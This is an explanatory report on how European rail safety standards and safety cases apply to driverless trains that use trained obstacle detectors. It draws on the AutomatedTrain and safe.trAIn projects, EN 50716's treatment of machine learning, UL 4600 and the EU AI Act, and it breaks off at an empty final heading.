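# Safety cases and safety metrics for learning-enabled autonomous systems under conventional standards, with rail as the example

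## Safety cases, machine learning and driverless trains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft, railway signalling and offshore platforms, usually because a regulator or an independent assessor has to agree before the system may operate. The British offshore industry adopted them after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry recommended that each operator explain in writing why its own installation was safe, instead of only complying with rules that somebody else had written. On a railway, too, whoever wants to run the system has to show that it is safe.

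The European rail standards for safety cases, the EN 50126 family, were developed around software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance and do not change afterwards. A driverless train on open track also needs software that recognises a person on the rails, which in practice engineers build by training a model on examples. A system that uses a trained model for at least one function is a learning-enabled system, and the model is its learned component.

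### Hazards, risks and a written argument

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. For the train, one hazard is that it keeps moving towards a person on the track without braking; the accident is the collision. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A detector can make a mistake without creating the hazard. If it misses a person who is present, that is a false negative, but a camera takes many pictures a second, and the detector may find the person in the next one while the train still has plenty of room to stop.

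Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and in plain prose it is hard to see which piece of evidence holds up which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, draws the argument as a tree. Claims sit at the top and break down into narrower claims, until each is narrow enough for some piece of evidence to settle it. A strategy explains each breakdown. Here are four lines from such a tree, with invented numbers:

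- Claim: The train detects persons on the track in time to stop.
- Strategy: Argue separately for each combination of light, weather and speed that the train will meet.
- Sub-claim: By day, in dry weather and at up to 40 km/h, the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 persons on the track.
- Evidence: A report on 3,000 staged encounters in those conditions, without a single miss.

A record of 3,000 encounters without a miss supports the sub-claim with roughly 95% confidence, because if the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a record would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. Passing the same mannequin at the same spot 3,000 times provides little more evidence than passing it a handful of times.

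The strategy line is easier to overlook and probably weaker, because it assumes that somebody has listed all the conditions that matter. If the list leaves out low sun on wet rails, the tree still looks complete.

### How a detection model comes about

The detector in the example is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in the pixel values of a camera image or the distance measurements of a lidar (a laser scanner), and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a score between 0 and 1. Millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which boxes it outputs. Before training, the parameters are random, so the boxes are random too.

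Before training, people draw the correct boxes by hand on thousands of recordings. A training program then runs the network on a labelled picture and computes how far its boxes are from the correct ones. For each parameter, the program works out which direction of change would reduce the error and moves the parameter slightly that way. It repeats this, picture after picture, for a very long time.

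A model has no direct way to learn to recognise types of object that its training labels leave out. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's programme for digital rail, offers data sets for driverless operation with 23 labelled classes of object. The list on its *AutomatedTrain* project page includes persons, prams, wheelchairs, animals, road vehicles, flames and smoke, but not fallen trees or boulders. A train that could recognise only those classes would need some other way to detect other obstacles on the track.

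A low error on the training pictures proves little, because a large network can simply memorise them. Developers therefore hold back a second set of recordings, the validation set, which they use to compare versions of the model and to choose the score above which the train should take a box seriously. Those choices in turn fit the model to the validation set, so a third set, the test set, stays out of reach until the end. (Railway engineers use "validation" for something else, the check that a finished system serves its intended use. Both meanings turn up in the same projects.)

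Training and test sets are hard to keep separate because consecutive pictures from a moving train are nearly identical. If one lands in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memorisation. *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a stricter check. Two trains carry nearly the same sensors but different detection software, and engineers run each program on raw data from the other train to find out whether it works on data it has not memorised. They tried to mount the sensors in matching positions on both trains but only partly succeeded because the train bodies differ, so they convert the measurements into a common coordinate system to compensate. This precaution shows how narrow a model's competence can be, since the software is less likely to produce sensible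 results from the other train's data the further apart the mounting positions are.

It is hard to write rules that describe what a person looks like. A rule such as "taller than wide, about 1.7 metres, two legs" fails for a child, for someone in a long coat, and for someone lying across the rail, and it also matches some signal posts. Every exception needs a further rule, and the rules begin to contradict one another. Training a network avoids this problem but makes the result harder to review. With ordinary software, a reviewer can look up the lines that handle a given case and compare them with the requirement. A trained network has no lines for crouching people, only parameters that each contribute a little to every case.

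How much this matters for the safety case depends on whether and when the parameters change afterwards. A frozen model's parameters do not change in service, so its test results still apply to the model on the train. Other models stay fixed on the train, but developers retrain them between releases, for example with new recordings from a winter that the first version handled badly. Each release then has new parameters, and the old test results apply only to the previous release. A system that learns in service changes its own parameters while it runs, so it may differ from the version an assessor approved minutes earlier. Rail projects use frozen models and retraining between releases. In the project that Weinbeer and colleagues describe, the train sends sensor data wirelessly to a data centre, and the partners test each software release in a laboratory before they try it on a vehicle.

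### Who watches the track

Railways describe automation on a scale of five Grades of Automation (GoA). Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an article from a German research institute that works on the safety of AI systems, gives them as follows:

| Grade | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver, on sight, with no automation |
| GoA1 | A driver, with technical assistance in some situations, such as braking |
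| GoA2 | The system drives between stops; a driver starts the train and works the doors |
| GoA3 | The system; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over the driving |
| GoA4 | The system; no driving staff on board, though a control centre can intervene |

The important change here is from GoA2 to GoA3. Up to GoA2, a driver at the front watches the track. The Hamburg S-Bahn trains that Deutsche Bahn and Siemens presented in October 2021 drive themselves, but according to Siemens' *Weltpremiere* (2021), drivers stay on board to supervise journeys with passengers. At GoA3, a member of staff is still on the train but may be in another carriage, for example helping with a wheelchair ramp.

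Metros have run without drivers for decades. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983, long before any software could tell a person from an object. Such lines did not need that ability because their builders kept people off the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and often platform doors. Signalling kept the trains apart, and engineers could specify its logic completely. Where platforms have no doors, as on Vancouver's SkyTrain, sensors can stop the trains when something falls onto the track, without identifying what it is.

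The American debate of October 2026 is about railways of this closed kind. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that almost every US mass transit system still requires an operator on board. Honolulu already runs an elevated driverless line, and Los Angeles has an automated underground line under environmental review. In April, the board of Washington's transit authority backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion under which Red Line trains could run with nobody in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. The plan includes barriers that keep passengers off the tracks. Washington also has a reason for caution unrelated to machine learning, because nine people died in a collision on the same line in 2009. Federal investigators attributed the collision to a maintenance problem in the automated signalling.

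Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the Associated Press that a road, with all its obstacles, should be much harder to automate than a fixed rail system. That seems right for a metro behind barriers, but it is much less obvious for a country railway, which has level crossings, low platforms without doors, and long stretches where animals or people can walk onto the line. A train also cannot swerve, and it stops slowly. At a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared (a round figure), a train needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 756 metres from 140 km/h, excluding reaction time. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and the detector has to see at least as far as the train needs to stop.

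The running example is a driverless regional train on such a line. It carries passengers on open track. Cameras and lidars monitor the track ahead, a learned component reports people and obstacles, and conventional equipment applies the brakes. The German research project safe.trAIn studied this case for GoA3 and GoA4, prompted by a looming shortage of train drivers and the hope of reopening lines that are too expensive to staff. Fraunhofer IKS led the work on the safety case, which the project set out in GSN, and testing organisations from the TÜV group wrote a conceptual assessment of the result. This report also uses two other terms from the project. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a given system is designed to operate, and the operational domain model describes what any system would encounter on a particular line.

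### Hazard rates and integrity levels

At some point, "acceptably safe" has to be expressed as a number. On the railway, this is usually a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable frequency of a hazard per operating hour. For example, a fleet of 50 trains that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulates 200,000 operating hours a year. A THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow the hazard to occur 0.02 times a year across the fleet, or about once in 50 years.

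A safety integrity level (SIL) is a class from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function and how often it may fail dangerously. The bands below come from EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation of a single system.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, in |
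|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

Strictly, the tolerable hazard rate (THR) applies to a hazard, while the rate in the table applies to a single function that guards against it. Current editions of the standards call the function's rate a tolerable functional failure rate. The two rates are the same when only one function guards against the hazard. Often several functions do, and engineers then have to divide the THR among them.

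Nobody can confirm rates this low by test running. By the same arithmetic as in the GSN example, even the most lenient figure in the table, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years of continuous running for one train. The strict end of SIL 4 would take 10,000 times as long. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for electronic components from the known rates of the parts. Software does not wear out, and its faults are mistakes made in writing it, so the standards prescribe methods of specification, programming and review that become stricter with each level. An assessor who sees that a team followed the methods for SIL 4 accepts that dangerous mistakes are correspondingly unlikely. This inference is reasonable for code that people wrote and other people can read, but it is far from clear whether it holds for learned parameters, which nobody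 wrote.

### AutomatedTrain, September 2026

The AutomatedTrain project has gone part of the way towards putting the running example into practice on real track. DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, ran it with eight partners from July 2023 to September 2026, with about 42.6 million euros of federal funding. The train was meant to start up in its siding, test itself, drive to the platform for its first service of the day, and later return and park, which is a more modest aim than a driverless passenger service.

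A Siemens Mireo regional train ran without a driver at no more than 40 km/h at Wegberg-Wildenrath, Siemens' own test centre, according to the project's trade-fair handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026). An object detection system checked the route throughout, and the train could respond to an obstacle with its horn or its brakes. The public presentation followed on 8 September 2026 in Berlin-Spandau, according to a notice in the trade magazine Railvolution, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). The site belongs to a local railway, the Havelländische Eisenbahn, and Digitale Schiene Deutschland has a test field there. Siemens describes the journey as driverless in its own announcement, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, but does not say whether engineers or guests were on board.

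Some of the coverage made stronger claims. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) reported a first fully automated run in an open rail system, and Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, wrote that the partners had shown GoA4 to be technically possible on regular railway infrastructure. However, the run documented in the handbook took place inside a test centre. It was also not the first of its kind. Claij also notes that in 2023 the manufacturer CAF and the Dutch operator NS had a train drive itself a few kilometres, without passengers, from a yard to Groningen's main station.

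The Mireo runs show that automatic driving under ETCS (the European Train Control System, which sends movement permissions and speed limits to the train) works together with a digital map, precise positioning, sensors and brakes. Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann (2025) report on a different route to the same goal, a diesel train equipped to recognise signals itself, which they tested on lines without ETCS. The Mireo runs do not show how often the train would miss a person, and neither the handbook nor the announcement gives a figure. Siemens says that its onboard safety platform brings the train into a safe state in the event of any malfunction. A false negative need not involve a malfunction in that sense, because the system can fail to list a person on the track while the cameras, computer and network all work as designed.

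The project's evidence from the public network comes from the second vehicle, a Class 430 train of the Stuttgart S-Bahn. Its obstacle detection system, which Bosch supplied, ran in shadow mode, observing and recording without any control over the train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that a qualified driver drove every run because the vehicle is not authorised for driverless operation on the national network. The arrangement still needed a safety assessment. Weinbeer and colleagues report that it covered 50 points and found many of the changes relevant to safety but none "significant", the finding that would have triggered the full European risk assessment procedure. The assessors had to consider, for example, whether a wheel sensor could serve both the new equipment and the train control system,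 but not whether the detector finds people, since the driver remained responsible for that.

TÜV Süd independently assessed the driverless system's architecture and requirements specification, and the project followed the first five phases of the EN 50126 life cycle. Those phases run from the concept to the division of requirements among subsystems, and design, validation and acceptance come later. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's project page, the railway still lacks an approved, functionally safe way to judge a scene from sensors and digital maps. It also lacks an onboard computer that is powerful enough for this work and certified for rail use.

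## What the rail standards require and where a trained model does not fit

Anyone who wants to run the driverless train in the European Union has to deal with a regulation and three standards. Regulation 402/2013 is law and sets out how to assess the risk of a change to the railway. EN 50126 covers a system's life from concept to scrapping, EN 50129 covers the safety case, and EN 50716 covers software. Standards are voluntary in principle, but they become binding where European technical specifications for rail refer to them, and an assessor will want a reason for any departure from those that aren't binding.

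### One regulation and three standards

Regulation 402/2013 establishes the common safety method. The method applies to technical changes and to new operating rules or organisational structures, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of French companies and research institutes. The company that proposes a change first defines the system, its boundaries and its surroundings. A team of experts lists the foreseeable hazards in a hazard log. Unless a risk is broadly acceptable, the company must justify accepting it by using a recognised code of practice, a comparable existing system or an explicit risk estimate. The measures that support this justification become safety requirements, and the company must demonstrate that the finished system meets them.

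These steps do not depend on how the software was developed, so a trained model does not conflict with them. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, applied them at Deutsche Bahn to a robot that drives underneath high-speed trains and photographs them so that a model can look for cracks and torn cables. They could define the system and log its hazards in the usual way, but they also needed a code of practice for the model. With a research institute, they searched rulebooks from the rail, car, aviation and medical sectors and found none that covered the whole task. They also knew of no comparable system in long-term use, so they had to estimate the risk explicitly and work out their own safety requirements.

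EN 50126 divides the life of a system into twelve phases, ending with operation and decommissioning. The AutomatedTrain project followed the first five. Engineers often draw the phases as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and engineers test the growing system up the right side against the requirements at the same height. The second part of the standard contains methods for deriving safety integrity levels (SILs). It permits SILs only for electronic functions such as obstacle detection, so a fence that keeps people off the track cannot have one (NEK, 2017, a summary by the Norwegian standards body).

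The safety case itself is the subject of EN 50129. The 2018 edition divides it into six parts, which for the driverless train could contain the following:

| Part | Content for the driverless train |
|---|---|
| Definition of the system | The sensors, computers, software versions and interfaces that the case covers |
| Quality management report | Evidence that the company controlled its documents, suppliers and production |
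| Safety management report | The safety plan, the hazard log, and the reviews that independent people carried out |
| Technical safety report | Why the design is safe: how it works correctly, what happens when parts fail, how it copes with heat or vibration, and under what conditions the railway may use it |
| Related safety cases | The cases for the brakes and the train control system, on which this one relies |
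| Conclusion | The claim that the system is adequately safe, with any conditions |

A new edition, *Railway Application* (2026) from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, superseded it in May 2026. Most of the difficulty with a learned component is in the technical safety report, because that is where the team has to explain why the design works. For software, that explanation normally relies on EN 50716.

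EN 50716, or CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Under EN 50716, a team writes software requirements, then an architecture, a design for each component, and the code, each of which must implement the one before it. The people who verify and validate the software must not be those who specified, designed or programmed it, and at SIL 3 and 4 the validator must not report to the project manager. From SIL 1 upwards, an independent assessor also examines the work.

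For each level, tables in the standard rate individual techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or give no recommendation. SIL 1 and 2 share one set of ratings, and SIL 3 and 4 share a stricter set. Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, has lighter requirements and no assessor. The standard specifies methods in this detail because, as CENELEC states, there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults.

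### Specified first, then implemented, then held fixed

All three standards assume that someone first specifies the behaviour, someone else then implements it in a way that others can trace, and after that it changes only through a controlled process. For example, a specification might require the train to apply its emergency brake when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance plus 50 metres. The code is then written to meet that requirement, and anyone who later wants to increase the margin to 80 metres has to record the change, analyse its effects and test again.

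A frozen model meets the last of these conditions as well as any program does, but it does not meet the others because nobody wrote down its behaviour before training.

Treating the parameters as data does not solve this problem, because an engineer has nothing to check a network's parameters against. EN 50716 has rules for software that engineers configure with data, such as an interlocking program loaded with the layout of a particular station. Those rules work because each entry has a meaning. If the data put a signal at kilometre 12.4, an engineer can check the track plan to see whether it is there.

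In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) follow a 2021 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues and describe three areas where the conventional approach fails: traceability, test coverage and verification.

### Traceability from requirement to code

Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. EN 50716 requires this at SIL 3 and 4. For example, if a train must sound its horn when an obstacle is within 500 metres, an engineer can point to the lines that compare the distance with 500 and switch on the horn. If the railway changes the figure to 600, the engineer edits one line and knows which tests to repeat.

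Nobody can point to the part of a neural network that implements a requirement to detect crouching people. If the first version misses them, the developers add recordings and train again. Retraining can change nearly all the parameters, including those that helped the network detect standing people, so nobody can tell which tests need repeating. Nor can anyone say which requirement a given parameter serves, or whether it serves any.

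### Structural test coverage

Standards require two kinds of test coverage. Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that the tests exercise. Structural coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, measured in statements, branches (both outcomes of every decision) or whole paths through the program.

If an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, a short braking program might apply the emergency brake above 40 km/h and the service brake otherwise. If the obstacle is further away, the train carries on. A test with an obstacle 30 metres ahead at 60 km/h runs only the line for the emergency brake, so the tester needs two more cases to run the other two. If a line still has not run after the team has tested all the requirements, it is worth checking, because a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may do something that nobody asked for.

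For a neural network, the same measure gives almost no information. The program consists largely of loops that multiply values by parameters, add up the results, replace negative sums with zero and pass everything on to the next layer. Every image goes through all these loops, even an image of empty sky. The only frequent decision is whether a sum is negative, and a single image usually produces both outcomes many times. One image can therefore achieve full statement and branch coverage, apart from a few lines that handle a detected box, without showing whether the network detects people on the track.

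Counting branches more finely produces too many combinations to test. If every check for a negative value in the network counts as a branch, 1,000 checks allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, and image networks have far more checks than that. Researchers have proposed intermediate measures, such as the share of the network's units that at least one test activates. EN 50716 would permit such a measure if the team could justify it, but Thomas and Conrad find no universally accepted approach.

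### Verification by human review

Source code under EN 50716 must be readable and understandable, so that a second person can check it against the design and find mistakes without running the program. For example, a programmer might calculate the stopping distance in metres as half the square of the speed, but enter the speed in km/h instead of metres per second. At 40 km/h, the program would then give 800 metres instead of about 62. Anyone who knows the formula can find this error by reading the code.

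Reading a network's parameters does not reveal errors of this kind. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A train's detector could similarly come to rely on orange vests if most of the people in its training recordings were track workers wearing them. Testing would reveal this only if somebody thought to include people in dark coats. Some methods can prove that certain small changes to a picture will not alter a network's output, but according to the National Academies they cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on tests.

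Thomas and Conrad consider the verification objectives partly achievable because tests on suitable data support some of them. But tests alone cannot confirm the low failure rates that a safety integrity level (SIL) requires, so losing review as a verification method is still a serious problem.

### Machine learning in EN 50716

The table of architecture techniques in EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning, with no recommendation for or against their use at Basic Integrity. From SIL 1 to SIL 4 the entry is "NR", which stands for "positively Not Recommended", and a team that uses such a technique must record its reasons.

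Under EN 50716, a team may use machine learning even in a SIL 2 function if its reasons convince the assessor. The literature sometimes describes the rail standards as forbidding this. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska cite a 2019 conference paper for the claim that the standards of the time expressly forbade AI components above SIL 1. Delseny and colleagues describe the older EN 50128 more mildly, as accepting AI at the lowest level and not recommending it above. A team that uses machine learning under EN 50716 does lose an important protection, though. For ordinary software, the standard lists approved combinations of techniques, and if a team picks one, the assessor has to accept the choice and can only check whether the team applied it correctly. None of these combinations includes machine learning, so the team must justify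 its approach from scratch.

The standard also has an annex on the subject, which is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. CENELEC points out there that much of the work remains ordinary software engineering. People write the program that trains the model and the platform software that runs it, and they can do so under the existing rules. For the trained result, the annex names four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can be relied on to solve:

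- The training data must be accurate, and complete enough that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so nobody knows how much of it the tests have covered.
- Developers use machine learning because it generalises to cases that they did not specify, which makes it hard to check whether it has learned the right function.
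- A network works with statistical correlations, not causes, so that a small change to a picture can completely change the result.

The annex does not give a figure for "sufficiently unlikely", list tests that could replace code analysis, or describe a rationale that would satisfy an assessor. When the standard appeared in 2023, CENELEC judged that there was no generally recognised good practice to refer to.

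A planned amendment will probably not make the detector much easier to justify. The draft, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026 with a deadline of 26 June, and CENELEC's catalogue lists publication for April 2027. It rewrites the annex and adds guidance on AI tools in software development, including generative AI, but introduces no new technical requirements. One aim listed in the Estonian standards body's entry, EVS (2026), is to acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not critical to safety. The amendment may be useful to a team that wants a language model to help write its software, but a team that has to justify obstacle detection at SIL 1 or above will face much the same table.

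### Keeping the learned component outside the safety function

One way to avoid the gap is to build the system so that its safety does not depend on the learned component, as in the shadow-mode tests on the Stuttgart S-Bahn. There is a strong case for doing this wherever possible, because the existing standards then suffice.

A train running without a driver on an open line would need another way to detect obstacles. A conventional program could use lidar measurements to check whether anything is in the space the train needs, and brake if it finds something. The learned component could add earlier warnings and identify the type of object for the control centre. It could also trigger the brakes, but never release them.

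In this design, the conventional program may not be able to tell a child from a plastic bag or a branch, so it has to stop for all of them. Frequent emergency stops can make standing passengers fall, and Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such trains. Letting the learned component overrule the conventional program when it recognises a plastic bag could prevent unnecessary stops, but a wrong label could then send the train into a person, which makes the learned component part of the safety function again.

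### Arguing equivalence

A team can also keep the learned component in the safety function, but it must then identify the purpose of each requirement and argue that other measures achieve it. Thomas and Conrad propose partial substitutes, several of which rely on the micro-ODD, a small and precisely described part of the operational design domain. One micro-ODD could be "an adult standing on dry track by day, 100 to 200 metres ahead". The following table lists such substitutes alongside the three mismatches.

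| Requirement | Purpose | Possible substitute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | No requirement without an implementation, and no code without a requirement | Requirements for each micro-ODD, which engineers trace to training data and tests | The link to particular parameters |
| Structural coverage | Finding untested code and unintended functions | Tests with unusual scenes; methods that show which part of a picture decided the result | An accepted measure of when the tests are complete |
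| Human review | Finding mistakes that tests miss | Review of the recordings and labels; tests on independent data | What the network has made of the data |

This approach stays within a framework that assessors know, and EN 50716 expressly allows for it. The last column gives the arguments against it. Thomas and Conrad themselves expect that such measures could bring a learned component to roughly Basic Integrity, or perhaps to the first safety integrity level above it. They consider this too low for most safety-critical uses and rely on the architecture around the component to provide the remaining safety integrity. Each project also has to convince its own assessor anew.

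European rail law has a comparable procedure for products that do not fit its technical specifications. According to Delseny and colleagues, the manufacturer of an "innovative solution" lists where the product departs from the specification and submits the list to the European Commission. If the Commission approves, the next revision adds new specifications and a new assessment method. A successful application would therefore also help later manufacturers, unlike a private agreement with an assessor.

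### Importing guidance from cars and aircraft

Other industries have gone further than rail in writing rules for learned components. A rail project can use their rules, because Regulation 402/2013 allows codes of practice that are not widely recognised in the railway sector if the company justifies them and the assessment body accepts them.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as a working detector missing a person. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. For the train, low sun on wet rails might be an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody notices that the detector performs poorly in it, which makes it a known one. Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios, improve the system and repeat until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

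Delseny and colleagues report an example from the standard in which developers calculate how far they have to drive to test an automatic emergency brake. The developers require that the system cause its hazard less often than rear-end collisions happen without the system. With an invented rate of one collision per million kilometres, driving about 3 million kilometres without the hazard would support that claim at 95% confidence. The method suits a learned component well because it allows for the gaps that training data will always have. However, a team can only estimate how many unknown scenarios are left.

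ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI elements of a vehicle in more detail. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and gives general guidance on architectures. It complements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems. A rail project would have to adapt it, because ISO 26262 uses its own scale of integrity levels.

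Aviation may be the best field to consult on these mismatches, because its software standard, DO-178C, also requires traceability and structural coverage. A joint European and American document for aircraft products with AI, ED-324/ARP6983, has to address the same problem. Its publishers had planned to release it at the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found it still unreleased in January 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers functional safety and AI systems across all industries, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements. ISO/IEC planned to follow it with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

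Unlike these standards, ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, prescribes no particular techniques. It requires a complete safety case and provides long checklists of what the case must address. This makes it easier to apply to trains than a standard for car electronics, but the team and the assessor must decide how much evidence is enough.

### A thought experiment with UL 4600

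Haxthausen and colleagues tested how far UL 4600 could be applied to a railway. They designed, but did not build, a controller for autonomous trains on existing European track, and worked through the part of the standard's 2020 edition on autonomy.

Their design strictly separates conventional functions from learned ones. A core program supervises speed, permission to move and the brakes. They modelled its behaviour formally to show that it needs no AI, so that assessors could certify it under the rail standards. UL 4600 then has to cover only four perception functions: detecting obstacles, reading signals, locating the train exactly and watching passengers at the doors. Each function pairs a conventional program with an AI-based one, and a comparison program passes on the more cautious answer or reports a fault.

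The evaluation had three steps. Haxthausen and colleagues identified the hazards of each function and a response to each, such as an emergency stop if obstacle detection fails. They described the conditions for normal, degraded, remote-controlled and manual operation. Finally, they asked what a team would have to demonstrate for each perception function. For a trained network, the demands include the following:

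- The training data and test data must be separate, and both must cover everything that the train will meet, including rare events with severe consequences.
- Errors must not concentrate on one group. A door monitor that works well overall but regularly misses people in wheelchairs fails.
- The result must be right for the right reason. If the network recognises a child, it should do so by size and face, not because the child is carrying a doll.

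They also advise against letting the network learn in service. Engineers should instead retrain it as a maintenance task and evaluate it again before the train returns to operation.

Haxthausen and colleagues concluded that freight trains, metro trains and trams with this design could be certified. High-speed passenger trains could not, because the experimental evidence for reliable obstacle detection, which they took from a 2021 review, ended at 120 km/h. A train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h, but about 3.5 kilometres from 300 km/h. They do not list regional passenger trains, but speed is the only reason they give for the limit, so a regional train that stays below 120 km/h would seem to qualify as much as a freight train, which uses the same level crossings.

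The result is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. They found no step that a team could not carry out, but they did not show that any train would reach a particular hazard rate. They also left out the calculation of remaining risk that UL 4600 calls for, as beyond their scope. The result depends heavily on their assumption that the paired programs fail independently. Without the conventional program in each pair, they consider the train uncertifiable at present, because rail has far fewer training images than the car industry and failure rates estimated from them are less trustworthy.

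### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats mainline and urban railways differently. The version adopted in 2024 lists the rail interoperability directive among the product laws to which the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new rail specifications under the directive. Requirements from the Act would therefore reach the regional train through rail law.

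The interoperability directive, European Union (2016), excludes certain local and light-rail systems, although member states may include them voluntarily. A metro or tram outside the directive cannot be classified as high-risk by this route. The AI Act's own list of high-risk uses in infrastructure does not obviously cover it either, since the list names road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not railways. A driverless metro could therefore fall under fewer specific AI rules than a rural train, even if it carries many more people.

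The Act matters less to the safety case than its prominence suggests. At the end of 2024, Walter and Hegemann reported that it was still undecided whether Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot counted as high-risk. A high-risk classification would have changed little for them, because the hazard log already contained the requirements for such systems, including rules for data handling and record keeping. They also found that the Act had too little technical detail to help them show that the model was safe. Some of that detail may come from the joint AI committee of CENELEC and its sister organisation CEN, which had a draft on AI risk management out for comment in mid-2026, according to a NEK notice (2026).

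## Describing the line and identifying the hazards

Under both the common safety method and EN 50126, the company first defines the system and its surroundings and then lists the hazards. For the driverless regional train, this means describing one particular line, including its platforms, level crossings and weather, and working out how the train could hurt people there. Safety targets and tests are then set only for the hazards on the list.

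On a conventional railway, the driver makes up for many omissions in hazard identification. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers trust a human operator to react sensibly to situations nobody foresaw. Without an operator, engineers need much more confidence in advance that they know all the hazardous situations.

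### Rain and darkness on a fixed route

An operational design domain (ODD) is specific to a system, while an operational domain model (ODM) is specific to a place. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, explain the difference with rain and darkness. A team that works with an ODD asks whether its train can run in the rain, in the dark, and in both at once. A team that starts from an ODM notes that the line has rain and darkness, and handling both becomes a requirement for every train that runs there.

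The choice matters most when the product can't handle some of the conditions on the line. If a detector performs poorly on wet nights, the supplier can exclude them from the ODD, and the ODD is still correct. The ODM still includes them, because it rains at night on this line whichever train the operator buys. Comparing the two documents reveals the gap, which the operator then has to close with a better detector, a lower speed, a driver on wet nights or a cancelled service. A train that runs into rain halfway along a single track has fewer options than a robotaxi, which can take another street or wait at the kerb.

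Hunter and colleagues also prefer the ODM because an ODD can become too large to manage. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations, while an ODM needs only ten entries. The shorter description probably saves less work than it seems to. A detector may work in daytime rain and on dry nights but fail on wet nights, when the headlights reflect off the ballast. The team still has to find out which combinations are dangerous, and listing rain and darkness separately does not help with that.

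Other researchers do not separate the terms so strictly. Osborne and Hawkins quote six definitions of the ODD that partly contradict one another, and they introduced the ODM partly to avoid the confusion. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, call the two terms analogous and say they wanted a name that did not sound restricted to road vehicles. The strict distinction is worth keeping for a railway, because the line and the train usually belong to different companies and each can write the document about the part it knows best.

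German railways now have a standard vocabulary for describing the ODD. Fraunhofer IKS developed a classification of operating conditions in the safe.trAIn project, and the German standards body, DIN, published it as *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*. Its headings make it harder to forget a whole category, such as weather or track layout, but they don't identify hazards specific to one line, such as schoolchildren taking a short cut across the track at kilometre 12.

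### How much detail the description needs

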